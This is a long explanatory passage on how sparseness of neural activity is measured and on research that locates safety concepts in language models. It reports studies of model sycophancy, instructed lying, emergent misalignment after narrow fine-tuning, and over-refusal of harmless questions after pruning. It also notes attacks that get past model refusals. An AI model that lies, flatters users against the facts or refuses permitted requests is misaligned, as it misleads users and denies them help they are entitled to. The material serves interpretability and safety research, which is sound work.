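Counting units above a threshold is the simplest method, and it works well when inactive units are exactly zero. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained with a penalty on activity. Over about a million tokens, fewer than 30 neurons per layer were active on average. The first two layers had the fewest active neurons, and the number peaked in the first half of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations are almost never exactly zero, so the count depends on the threshold. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports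 that about 0.5 percent of the recorded cells in awake macaques exceeded half of the maximal response, a share that would have been larger with a lower threshold.

The Treves-Rolls index, *a*, needs no threshold. The raw responses have a mean of 2 and their squares have a mean of 9.8, so *a* is 2² ÷ 9.8, or 0.41. If *k* of *N* units are equally active and the rest are silent, *a* is *k*/*N* and the participation ratio is *k*. The participation ratio of 4.1 therefore means that activity is about as concentrated as if four of the ten units shared it equally.

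The rescaled version *S*, which Berkes and colleagues credit to Vinje and Gallant, reverses the direction of the index and stretches it to run from 0 to 1. Papers cite both versions under the same name, so they are easy to confuse. The average of 0.65 that Rolls reported for 68 images is 0.36 on the *S* scale. For an exponential distribution, in which stronger responses are steadily rarer, both versions give 0.5 when there are many units.

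The indices *a*, *S*, Hoyer and the participation ratio are the same measurement on different scales when the number of units is fixed. Each depends only on *N* and the ratio of Σ*r* to √Σ*r*², so they always rank two populations of equal size in the same order of sparseness. Agreement between *S* and Hoyer is therefore not independent confirmation of a result. Their values can still differ widely. If 10 percent of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer were equally active and the rest silent, *S* would be 0.90 and Hoyer 0.69.

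Berkes and colleagues compared two separate measures of sparseness, *S* and the share above a threshold, in recordings from the visual cortex of 15 ferrets at ages from eye opening to adulthood. Sparseness fell with age on both indices, and so did lifetime sparseness. The direction of such a change is easier to interpret than the absolute values, as long as the rest of the measurement stays the same.

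Subtracting the baseline changes most of the indices substantially. For example, *a* equals mean² ÷ (mean² + variance). Subtracting 1 from every response cuts the mean from 2 to 1 but leaves the variance at 5.8, so *a* drops from 4/9.8 to 1/6.8. Kurtosis doesn't change, because it depends only on distances from the mean. Rolls's average dropped for the same reason as *a* when he subtracted resting activity. He also reports the raw figure because the next cell in the chain receives the raw firing rate, including the spontaneous part. The baseline-subtracted figure describes how a stimulus changes the activity.

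The index *a* is undefined when every unit in a population is silent, because the formula gives 0 ÷ 0. Berkes and colleagues dropped such moments from their data. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (2023) notes that intuition gives no clear answer either, because a list of zeros is sparse when judged by how many elements are important but dense when judged by how evenly they share the total.

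### When two good indices disagree

Subtracting a baseline raises *S*, Hoyer and Gini together, but these indices can also disagree about which of two populations is sparser. Compare these two, again with ten units each:

| | One 10 and nine 1s | Five 2s and five 0s | Sparser population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treves-Rolls *a* (low is sparse) | 0.33 | 0.50 | one 10 and nine 1s |
| Gini (high is sparse) | 0.43 | 0.50 | five 2s and five 0s |

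The Treves-Rolls index squares the responses, so a single large response strongly affects the score. The Gini index weights responses by rank, so silent units raise the score more. It is based on a curve showing the share of total activity that comes from the weakest 10 percent of units, the weakest 20 percent, and so on. If all responses are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. The Gini index is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve.

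These two curves cross. The weakest half of the units contributes 26 percent of the activity in the first population and none in the second, which makes the second look sparser. But the strongest unit contributes 53 percent in the first and 20 percent in the second, which makes the first look sparser. If the curves did not cross, Gini and Treves-Rolls would have to rank the populations the same way. After rescaling the totals to match, one could then turn the sparser population into the other by repeatedly moving activity from stronger to weaker units, and each move makes the population less sparse by both indices.

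The choice between the two indices depends on the purpose. Treves-Rolls is better for finding a single dominant unit to monitor, because it rates the population with the 10 as sparser. Gini, or a count of silent units, is better for measuring how much of the network can be ignored, because five units in the other population are silent.

### Negative activations

The Treves-Rolls index suits firing rates but can give invalid values for language models, whose activations can be negative. For example, four units with activations of 5, −5, 5 and −5 have a mean of zero, so *a* is 0, which indicates perfect sparseness even though every unit is equally active. With four units and no negative values, *a* can't go below 0.25 and *S* can't exceed 1, but in this example *S* is 1.33.

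The uncorrected index also fails on realistic activity. If a layer's activations are random values from a bell curve centred on zero, positive and negative values largely cancel, and the average value of *a* is 1/*N*. A layer with only one active neuron has exactly the same score. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, both cases give about 0.00007, so the uncorrected index doesn't distinguish a completely dense code from a localist one.

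There are three common repairs, and they give different answers:

| Treatment before computing *a* | 5, −5, 5, −5 | Many random values centred on zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 1/*N* |
| Absolute values | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Squares | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Separate positive and negative channels | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The usual way to handle negative activations is to take their absolute values, as Berkes and colleagues do in their formula. This assumes that zero is the true resting point and that −5 matters as much as 5. If a neuron rests at −0.5, the index counts that resting value as activity.

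Squaring also removes the signs, but it gives large values much more weight. Squaring the ten responses in the worked example lowers their participation ratio from 4.1 to 1.4. This makes sense if the patterns that neurons add to the residual stream are perpendicular, because the squared length of the total is then the sum of the squared contributions. It makes less sense if the patterns overlap, as they do in superposition. A researcher who reports that "1.4 neurons" carry something should say whether they squared the responses.

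The last repair assumes that positive and negative values mean different things, and splits each unit into two channels, one for positive values and one for the size of negative values. For a single input, this only halves the *a* that absolute values give, because at most one of each unit's channels can be nonzero. Splitting is more useful for lifetime sparseness. Consider a neuron that responds at 6 to one input out of ten, at −2 to eight others, and at 0 to the last. Absolute values give *a* = 0.71, which looks dense. Splitting gives 0.1 for the positive channel, which responds to only one input, and 0.8 for the negative channel, which responds equally to eight and so hardly discriminates among inputs.

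Biological evidence supports treating the signs separately. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from macaque areas V1 and V4 and trained neural networks to predict each cell's response to 1.2 million images. Many cells had a raised baseline, and one visual feature pushed their activity above it while a different feature pushed it below. Subtracting the baseline from such a cell's activity and setting negative results to zero discards its response to the second feature.

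Their own index was skewness, which measures whether a distribution has a longer tail on one side. It keeps the signs of the responses, but it misses sparseness when the two tails balance. If a cell responded at +9 to one image in a hundred, at −9 to another, and at baseline to the rest, skewness would be 0, which counts as non-sparse. Computed from absolute values, *a* would be 0.02, which is very sparse.

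### What a good index should do

No index suits every purpose, but *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) proposes six rules that any index should follow. Four come from the economist Hugh Dalton's work on wealth inequality, which applies here because a few members hold most of the total in both an unequal society and a sparse set of responses.

- **Robin Hood:** moving activity from a stronger unit to a weaker one lowers sparseness, as long as the stronger one stays ahead. The responses 0, 1, 3, 5 are sparser than 0, 2, 3, 4.
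- **Scaling:** multiplying every response by the same positive number changes nothing.
- **Rising Tide:** adding the same amount to every response lowers sparseness, unless all responses were equal to begin with.
- **Cloning:** adding an identical copy of the whole population changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** once one unit is strong enough, making it stronger still raises sparseness.
- **Babies:** adding a silent unit raises sparseness.

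Any index that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling must also satisfy Bill Gates. Moving the same fraction of activity from every other unit to the strongest one is Robin Hood in reverse, so sparseness rises. Scaling all the units up until the others return to their original values leaves sparseness unchanged. Only the strongest unit has then grown, and sparseness is higher than at the start. Hurley and Rickard prove in a similar way that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies.

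Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures, all on absolute values, and only Gini satisfied all six rules. Hoyer failed only Cloning. They did not test Treves-Rolls, but *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* later proved that the PQ Index family satisfies all six, and one member of that family equals 1 − √*a*, where *a* is the Treves-Rolls value. Treves-Rolls therefore satisfies them too, if low values are read as sparse. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) likewise lists both Gini and the PQ Index as satisfying all six. The rows below for indices that Hurley and Rickard did not test follow from the formulas.

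| Index | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above zero | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Treves-Rolls *a* | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rescaled *S* | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Kurtosis | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Hoyer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gini | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
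| Participation ratio | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

(*S* and Hoyer pass Babies except when a single unit is active. They are then already at 1 and can't rise.)

Hurley and Rickard's table wrongly lists the ratio √Σ*r*² ÷ Σ*r* as failing Rising Tide. At a fixed number of units, the ratio ranks populations exactly as Hoyer does, and the table correctly lists Hoyer as passing. In their own test case, raising 1, 3, 5 to 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 lowers the ratio from 0.66 to 0.64, as Rising Tide requires.

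Kurtosis does worst, and it can badly mislead anyone counting active neurons. Nine 1s and a 10 score 5.1, and so do nine 1s and a 1.1, because kurtosis depends on the shape of the distribution and not on how far the outlier lies from the other values. Nine 1s and a 0 also score 5.1, although nine of the ten units are active. Kurtosis is still useful for comparing the tails of distributions with a similar shape, which is how Lehky and colleagues use it.

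Treves-Rolls and Gini both pass all six rules, yet they ranked the two populations above in opposite orders, so the rules alone are not enough to choose an index. The rules are also open to dispute. Kurtosis fails Rising Tide because it ignores the baseline, which is an advantage for someone who considers the baseline irrelevant. Hurley and Rickard concede that Cloning is debatable for some applications, and that Gini and Hoyer both satisfy all the rules when the number of units is fixed.

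Cloning and Babies are the rules that matter most in practice for language models, because layers and dictionaries vary widely in size. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 16,384 features and someone adds another 16,384 that never become active. Then *a* halves, which makes the code look twice as sparse, but the participation ratio stays the same. If the added features are instead exact copies of the old ones, *a* stays the same and the participation ratio doubles. Reporting the participation ratio together with *N* lets a reader see both effects.

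### Sparse does not mean selective for a concept

None of these indices depends on what the inputs are, so shuffling the columns of a response table leaves every lifetime score unchanged. A neuron that responds only to the ten threats in a set of a thousand texts has the same score, *a* = 0.01, as one that responds to ten unrelated texts. Selectivity measures how well a unit's activity separates one named category from everything else, so it requires labels.

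Measures of selectivity have problems of their own. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, using the 721,536 training images that it classified correctly. One unit looked like a detector for monarch butterflies:

| What they measured | Result for the same unit |
|---|---|
| Share of monarchs among the 60 images that activated it most | 0.98 |
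| Difference between its mean activation for monarchs and for other images, divided by the sum of the two means | 0.92 |
| Share of monarchs above a threshold minus share of other images above it, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Share of all monarchs that were among its top 60 images | 0.05 |

The high scores are accurate but easy to misread. Nearly all of the top 60 images were monarchs, but the set contained 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 95 percent of the monarchs. Seventy-two monarchs did not activate the unit at all. A lower threshold catches far more monarchs but also admits many other images. Gale and colleagues report that with the threshold set to best balance these two errors, over 99 percent of the images above it were not monarchs. Only about one image in 580 shows a monarch, so even a small share of the other images can outnumber the monarchs.

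The measure based on means is particularly misleading because it mixes selectivity with sparseness. The unit did not activate on about 83 percent of all images, which lowers its average for non-butterflies and raises its score, even though tens of thousands of non-butterfly images do activate it. In one of the network's later layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues tested scored above 0.9 on this measure. Yet they found no unit in the hidden layers that responded more strongly to every image of one class than to any image of another class. The best unit by a related measure responded more strongly to 8 percent of monarchs than to any image of another class.

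A neuron whose strongest activations all come from deceptive texts may still be a poor detector of deception. It may miss most deceptive texts, and if deception is rare, most of the texts that activate it may not be deceptive. Researchers often label neurons and features by looking at their top examples, which can't reveal either problem.

A unit can also be perfectly selective without being sparse. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small networks to sort patterns into ten classes and found some "selectively off" units, which are active for every class except one. If the classes are equally common, such a unit responds to 90 percent of inputs, so it counts as dense on any index based on how few inputs activate a unit, even though its inactivity identifies the remaining class without error. They link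 the appearance of these units in artificial networks to the lack of an energy cost for activation.

Papers on language models also use "sparse" to mean that only a small share of neurons is tied to one concept. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that less than 1 percent of neurons carry information about whether the model's current attempt at a task will succeed. This share doesn't measure how many neurons are active at once, since the rest may be active for other reasons, or how often the selected neurons respond. The paper also argues that a small group of neurons could in principle be enough, because the chance of success is a single number. It acknowledges that this doesn't prove the neurons must be few, so the evidence that they are comes from its experiments.

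The indices can still help measure how localized a concept is if they are applied to something specific to the concept. Suppose eight neurons have average activations of 2, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 on ordinary messages and 6, 2, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 on threats. The participation ratio for the threats is 7.5, so threats activate nearly the whole population. But the difference between the two averages is 4, −3, 1 and five zeros, and its participation ratio on absolute values is only 2.5. This difference is concentrated in two or three neurons, though rotating the axes would change the figure. Without absolute values, the formula gives 0.15 of a neuron, which makes no sense. Differences between averages nearly always have mixed signs, so this error is most likely in the comparisons where the index is most useful.

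One can apply the same calculation to a probe's coefficients or to the damage from removing each neuron in turn. The results may differ, just as the number of neurons counted in the mail filter depended on the criterion.

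## The view that a few neurons or weights carry the concept

The best evidence that safety concepts are localized comes from experiments that switch off a tiny part of a model. If the model loses one ability and keeps the rest, that part probably contributed specifically to that ability. Since 2024, studies have reported such parts for harmful text, safe behaviour, truthful answers and lying. The most thorough is the pruning study by Orgad and colleagues, who conclude that the ability to write harmful text depends on a compact set of weights used for many kinds of harm and few other purposes.

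### Scoring the weights

Testing 8 billion weights by removing them one at a time would take 8 billion experiments, so Orgad and colleagues estimate the effect of each removal. They start from a harmful request with a harmful reply and compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives that reply. The loss rises as the reply becomes less likely. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases, and standard training software computes it for every weight in one pass. The score is

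score = weight × gradient of the loss.

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus its score, so a negative score means the harmful reply would become less likely without the weight. The researchers average the scores over 412 harmful requests and replies, and take the weights with the most negative averages as candidates for pruning.

The original pruning method used the absolute value of the score, which groups weights that support a harmful reply with weights that work against it. Keeping the sign separates them.

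Many of the candidates also do ordinary work, such as producing grammatical sentences. The researchers therefore score all the weights again on 412 harmless instructions and answers, and drop from the list any weight that ranks high there. In this second round they do use absolute values, because they want to protect every weight with a large influence in either direction. Four invented weights show how the selection works:

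| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful replies | Score | Important for harmless tasks | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | no | yes |
| B | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.18 | yes | no |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | no | no |
| D | 0.01 | −0.4 | −0.004 | no | no |

The score is a linear estimate that treats each weight as if it were the only one removed. Weights that compensate for each other's removal, as neurons B and C did in the mail filter, could therefore get low scores and be left off the list.

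### What the pruned models lost

Orgad and colleagues ran the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights. The pruned sets made up about 0.0005 percent of the weights, or about 40,000 in a model with 8 billion.

They tested the models on new requests from five categories: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. A classifier rated each reply from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and whether the content was specific enough to be useful, so a rambling reply scored low even if it didn't refuse. The models normally refuse such requests, so the tests used attacks that get past refusal.

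Across five additional kinds of attack, pruning cut the harmfulness score by 32 to more than 99 percent, depending on the model and the attack. In the hardest condition, with refusal fully disabled, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46 after pruning. The pruned weights clearly matter a great deal, but a good part of the ability can survive without them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also restores some of the lost ability.

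Other abilities declined much less. Llama's accuracy fell from 68 to 64 percent on trivia questions and from an average of 63 to 58 percent on a set of reasoning tests. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model fell four percentage points on each.

Two controls are evidence against general damage as the explanation. In the first, the researchers pruned random weights, matched to the original set in number and size within each weight matrix. This changed neither the harmfulness of the replies nor the models' other abilities. In the second, they kept the top-ranked weights and pruned a similar number ranked just below them. Harmfulness fell less than when the top-ranked weights were pruned, and the difference was greater in the larger models. The ranking therefore identifies the weights that matter most, but there is no sharp cutoff between them and the rest.

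The case for a single mechanism rests on evidence that pruning weights linked to one type of harm also reduces other types. The researchers scored weights using examples from one category, such as malware, after removing every example that also belonged to a second category, such as hate speech. They then pruned the model based on those scores and tested it only on the second category. Harmful output fell substantially for every pair they tried. The sets of weights selected from different categories also overlapped consistently, and shared almost no weights with a set selected from trivia questions.

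To test whether this method can cut any ability out of a model, Orgad and colleagues applied it to factual knowledge, with scores based on the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions. It did not remove factual knowledge cleanly, because the ability to write harmful text fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy in all three models. Some of that joint decline is unsurprising, since useful instructions for causing harm have to contain facts. But the effect is asymmetric, because removing the weights for harmful text left most factual knowledge in place.

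This doesn't quite contradict the prediction drawn from Plaut and McClelland that arbitrary pairings, such as names and faces, should be stored more locally than general judgements. The control targeted factual recall as a whole, so each fact could still have its own small set of weights. An average over 1,000 questions would then mostly pick up the weights that all the facts share.

### Writing harmful text and recognizing it

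The pruned models could mostly still recognize and explain harm once the researchers bypassed their refusals. This is the main reason to think that the pruned weights are used to produce harmful content, not to represent the whole concept. The table gives the figures for two models, all measured with refusals bypassed.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
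| Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

Orgad and colleagues describe recognition as largely preserved, which fits the third row better than the fourth. The pruned Llama model called almost a third of harmless requests harmful, so it was still sensitive to harm but had lost some of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This loss is still small compared with the collapse in harmful output.

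The researchers also selected separate sets of weights for refusing, explaining and detecting harm. Any two of these sets shared less than 3.3 percent of their weights. In the Qwen model, pruning the detection weights removed detection and left the other abilities mostly intact. In Llama, the researchers found no set of weights whose removal had this effect. Detection, trivia accuracy and the coherence of the text all declined together. A model can therefore have a compact set of weights for producing harmful text while its recognition of harm is entangled with its general language ability.

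### Where the separation comes from

Nobody trains a model to have a set of weights used only for writing harmful text. Orgad and colleagues attribute these weights to alignment training, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests. Their best evidence comes from OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions saved at successive stages of training. For each version, the researchers looked for the largest reduction in harmful output that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than ten points.

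| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Reduction when the model could still refuse | Reduction with refusal out of action |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Midtraining | 54.7% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimization | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample answers, and in preference optimization it learns to favour the better of two answers. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, so the effect shrank when refusal was disabled. The effect persisted without refusal after preference optimization. The separation therefore seems to develop in two steps, with refusal first and a deeper reorganization later.

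Ten points is a large allowance for a model that answers only about 44 percent of the trivia questions correctly. With a limit of five points, the last two figures in the right-hand column fall to 83.1 and 72.8 percent, still about double the figure for supervised fine-tuning. These results also come from one training run of one model, and the researchers say a controlled experiment is needed to show whether preference optimization itself is the cause.

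Comparisons between finished models only partly support the account. Llama 3.1 8B fits it well. Within the same ten-point limit, pruning cut its harmful output by 57.2 percent before alignment training and 94.9 percent after it. In Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the cut was only 39.7 percent with refusal disabled. But in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the cut was 97.2 percent before alignment training and 96.3 percent after it, so alignment training doesn't explain the result. Orgad and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data already contained examples of refusal, because the pretrained model refused or added warnings in 48 percent of cases. That can't be the whole explanation, since the midtraining version of OLMo 3 did so in 45 percent of cases and separated poorly.

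Localization also depends on model size. In Qwen2.5, the ability to produce harmful output could not be separated from other abilities at 1.5 billion weights. It could be separated at 7 billion, though with considerable damage to other abilities, and was most separable at 14 and 32 billion. If the trend continues, results from small models will understate how localized this ability is in large ones.

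### Emergent misalignment

A shared set of weights would help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. For example, a model fine-tuned on dangerous medical advice may recommend theft to someone who asks about a troubled marriage. If the same small set of weights helps produce many kinds of bad answers, strengthening those weights through medical training should make bad answers more likely on other topics too.

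Orgad and colleagues tested this with three sets of 6,000 examples each, covering bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples from one set, used its answers to the other 1,000 questions to score and select weights, and pruned those weights from the original model. They then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject area of the training data.

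Pruning reduced emergent misalignment substantially, and in most cases it worked about as well when the weights were selected using questions from a different area. Pruning random weights had no effect. The pruned models still learned the narrow behaviour as thoroughly as unpruned ones, even on the questions used to select the weights, so pruning limited how far the behaviour spread without blocking the training.

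The result also limits the claim that a single mechanism produces harm. When the researchers instead pruned the weights for answering harmful requests, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. Complying with a request for malware and giving reckless advice in response to an innocent question are both called harmful, but they appear to depend on different weights.

### Few in number, but not close together

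"Localized" can mean that a concept depends on few components or that those components lie close together. The weights for harmful text are few but not close together. Orgad and colleagues looked for a run of consecutive layers in which pruning these weights would have as much effect as pruning them across the whole model. They decided in advance to call a mechanism localized in the second sense if a quarter of the layers was enough.

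Refusal passed the test easily in all three models, with a run of five to seven layers, or 11 to 16 percent of the total, accounting for the full effect. Harmful text failed in all three because Llama needed 16 of its 32 layers and no run of up to half the layers was enough in the Qwen models.

The Llama figures suggest that the weights work jointly. Pruning the selected weights in the best 16 layers lowered the harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.32. Pruning them in only the best run of eight within those 16 lowered it to 0.61, about a sixth of the full reduction. If each layer contributed independently, the best eight should have achieved at least half of it.

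The number of weights is also a poor guide to how many neurons are involved. Each feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, so 40,000 weights could make up about three whole neurons, or they could be single weights in 40,000 different neurons, almost 9 percent of the model's feed-forward neurons. The first extreme is very unlikely because the weights are spread across layers.

These weights are also not enough by themselves, since a model left with only these weights collapsed. They may perform one step needed to produce harmful text, with most of the text's composition happening elsewhere in the model.

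### Safety neurons

In an earlier study, *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and asked which neurons are enough to make an unsafe model behave safely. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then further trained a copy of each to avoid harmful answers. The training method only rescaled neuron activations, so each neuron had the same role in both versions and the researchers could compare them directly.

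The researchers ran the safer and less safe copies on the same text and measured the root-mean-square difference in each neuron's activation over all answer tokens. Most neurons hardly changed. In Llama 2, only 876 of about 341,000 differed by more than 0.1. The researchers then let the less safe copy write an answer while replacing the activations of the most-changed neurons, at every token, with those from the safer copy.

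Replacing more neurons gradually improved safety. With about 20,000 replaced, the less safe copy reached over 90 percent of the safer copy's score. That is 5.7 percent of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4 percent in Mistral and 2.9 percent in Gemma. Replacing 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. More than 95 percent of the selected neurons were the same across five training runs with different random seeds.

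The 90 percent figure needs some care because it is a ratio of two scores from a model that rates how harmful an answer is. The zero point of those scores is arbitrary, so their ratio means little. A safer measure is how much of the improvement from safety training the 20,000 neurons recovered. On the main test, the published scores imply a recovery of 102 percent for Llama 2, 97 percent for Mistral and 81 percent for Gemma. On three other sets of harmful prompts, the recovery ranges from 67 to 104 percent. This is still a strong result for at most about one neuron in 20.

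Whether this result supports the view that a few neurons carry the concept depends on the standard of sparseness. A share of 5 percent is sparse by most of the indices used for brains, but 20,000 neurons are far too many to inspect one by one. They are also spread across many layers, mostly the deeper ones in Llama 2 and Mistral and the first and last ones in Gemma. The number also depends on where the researchers stopped. A classifier that used the activations of 1,500 of these neurons predicted whether an answer would be harmful with 79 percent accuracy on average, so a test of whether neurons carry a signal about harm would have produced a much smaller count than the test of sufficiency.

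Many of these neurons are also involved in helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues trained the models to be helpful instead of safe, the same method identified about 15,000 of the same neurons. Copying the helpful model's activations for these shared neurons into the safe model made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. Safety and helpfulness therefore differ more in the pattern of activity across the neurons than in which neurons are involved, which makes the code sparse and distributed rather than localist.

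### Truth neurons

The smallest counts of neurons come from research on truthfulness. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports between 35 and 655 in each of six models, including 37 in Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than one in 10,000 of its neurons. Others have reported similarly small groups for hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements.

Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to invite common misconceptions, and gave the models one true and one false answer to choose from. For each neuron, including units in the attention layers, they estimated how much the probability of an answer would change as the neuron's activation moved from a baseline to its actual value. A truth neuron had to raise the probability of the true answer more than it raised that of the false answer, and to rank among the most influential neurons on at least 40 percent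 of the questions. They selected neurons on half of the questions and ran the statistical tests on the other half, correcting for the number of neurons tested. Without the correction, testing 459,000 neurons at the usual 5 percent level would turn up about 23,000 by chance.

The next step was to hold the truth neurons at zero. The cutoff in the table is the minimum influence a neuron needed to stay on the list, relative to the most influential neuron. MMLU is a general knowledge test with four options per question.

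| Model | Cutoff | Truth neurons | TruthfulQA, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1% | 35 | 65.7%, 58.6% | 62.1%, 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | 114 | 55.6%, 49.9% | 51.9%, 44.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 655 | 50.8%, 49.4% | 50.8%, 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 37 | 62.2%, 43.3% | 61.3%, 53.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 17% | 181 | 58.1%, 50.0% | 45.2%, 44.7% |
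| OLMo 2 13B | 20% | 75 | 61.9%, 49.4% | 58.7%, 55.7% |

The best support for this view comes from Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off 37 neurons lowered its TruthfulQA score by 19 points, while switching off 37 random neurons did not lower it. The effect extended to a separate set of trivia questions, where accuracy fell in all six models, by 0.6 to 11.3 points.

The neuron counts are less informative because Li and colleagues adjusted the cutoff by hand for each model until accuracy dropped noticeably but the model could still follow instructions. A cutoff of 1 percent gave 35 neurons in one model and a cutoff of 25 percent gave 37 in another, so the similar totals do not mean that truth is equally concentrated in both. Choosing the cutoff by its effect also made it likely that they would find some effect.

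Guessing would score 50 percent on TruthfulQA, and OLMo 2 7B scored barely above that even before its 655 neurons were suppressed. Suppressing them lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points on TruthfulQA and by 22.7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it was then close to guessing. The neurons' function therefore isn't specific to truth. Llama 3.1 8B scored below 50 percent on TruthfulQA after suppression. It had either started to choose false answers more often than true ones or sometimes failed to give a valid choice, and we can't tell which from the total score.

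Like the weights for harmful text, the truth neurons are few and not all in one place, but they are more clustered than those weights. Most are in the middle layers, with a smaller group in later layers. The random neurons in the control came equally from all layers, so part of the difference between the two groups could arise because the middle layers are important in general. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by matching their random neurons layer by layer.

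### Attention heads for lying, and the problem of specificity

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that when a model was told to lie, switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced its false answers to the rate expected from its ordinary errors. The researchers searched step by step for the heads whose removal reduced lying most, using questions that the model almost always answered falsely when told to lie and rarely got wrong otherwise. The effect carried over to longer conversations. However, lying on instruction need not involve the strategic aims that Smith and colleagues require for deception.

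Heads that matter for lying may also matter for other tasks. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they write to the residual stream during instructed lying, and again during sycophancy, when a model agrees with a user's false claim. In Qwen3 8B, 25 of the top 34 heads were the same. The overlap was smaller in Microsoft's Phi-4, at 10 of 40, but still ten times what chance would give. The same heads also stood out when the models judged whether statements were true, so they may handle truth and falsehood in general, including during lying. However, how strongly a head writes doesn't show whether the model needs it for the task, and some heads may write strongly on any task.

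Pruning gives firmer evidence about sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a tiny set of weights whose removal made open models defer much less to users' mistaken beliefs, but also made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The weights supported a general tendency to revise answers in light of new information. Scores on standard tests stayed largely the same because those tests rarely require such revision, so the weights would look like a compact mechanism for sycophancy by the criteria applied to harmful text.

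Pruning the weights for harmful text has a similar side effect. Afterward, Llama 3.1 8B refused 70 percent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2 percent. The two Qwen models still answered about 90 percent of them at length, but often apologized first. A set of harmless examples protects only the abilities it includes, so a claim that some weights are used only for harmful text is only as strong as the range of other tasks tested.

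*Tripwire* (2026), a paper on defending models against misuse, similarly criticizes earlier searches for safety neurons for not limiting the number of neurons selected by mistake and for not separating neurons specific to safety from neurons that are important for everything. The large overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons is an example of the second problem. A small count shows that a behaviour depends on few components, but those components may carry something broader than the concept they are named after.

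## The view that a concept is one or a few directions spread over many neurons

A behaviour can depend on thousands of neurons and still have a simple description. Chen and colleagues had to replace the activity of about 20,000 neurons to make an unsafe model behave safely. If all of those neurons add a little to the residual stream along the same direction, a single number describes their joint effect. On this view, a safety concept takes up one or a few dimensions of the stream rather than being represented by any single neuron.

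A concept can therefore involve far more neurons than dimensions. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 along the same direction whenever a message is a complaint. Together they add 10, which later layers can easily detect. Removing any one neuron lowers the total by only 0.1%, so testing the neurons one at a time finds nothing. This concept involves 1,000 neurons and one dimension. A concept can't have more dimensions than neurons, because each neuron writes along only one direction.

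### Computing a difference of means

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to subtract activations without the concept from activations with it. Klindt and colleagues took an image network's activations for a pink ball, subtracted its activations for a ball, and added the result to its activations for an elephant. The sum was close to the activations for a pink elephant, so the difference works as a direction for "pink" whatever the object is.

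For language models, researchers usually average over many texts first, so that differences within each group mostly cancel out. The difference-of-means direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Here is an invented example with three activations and four messages:

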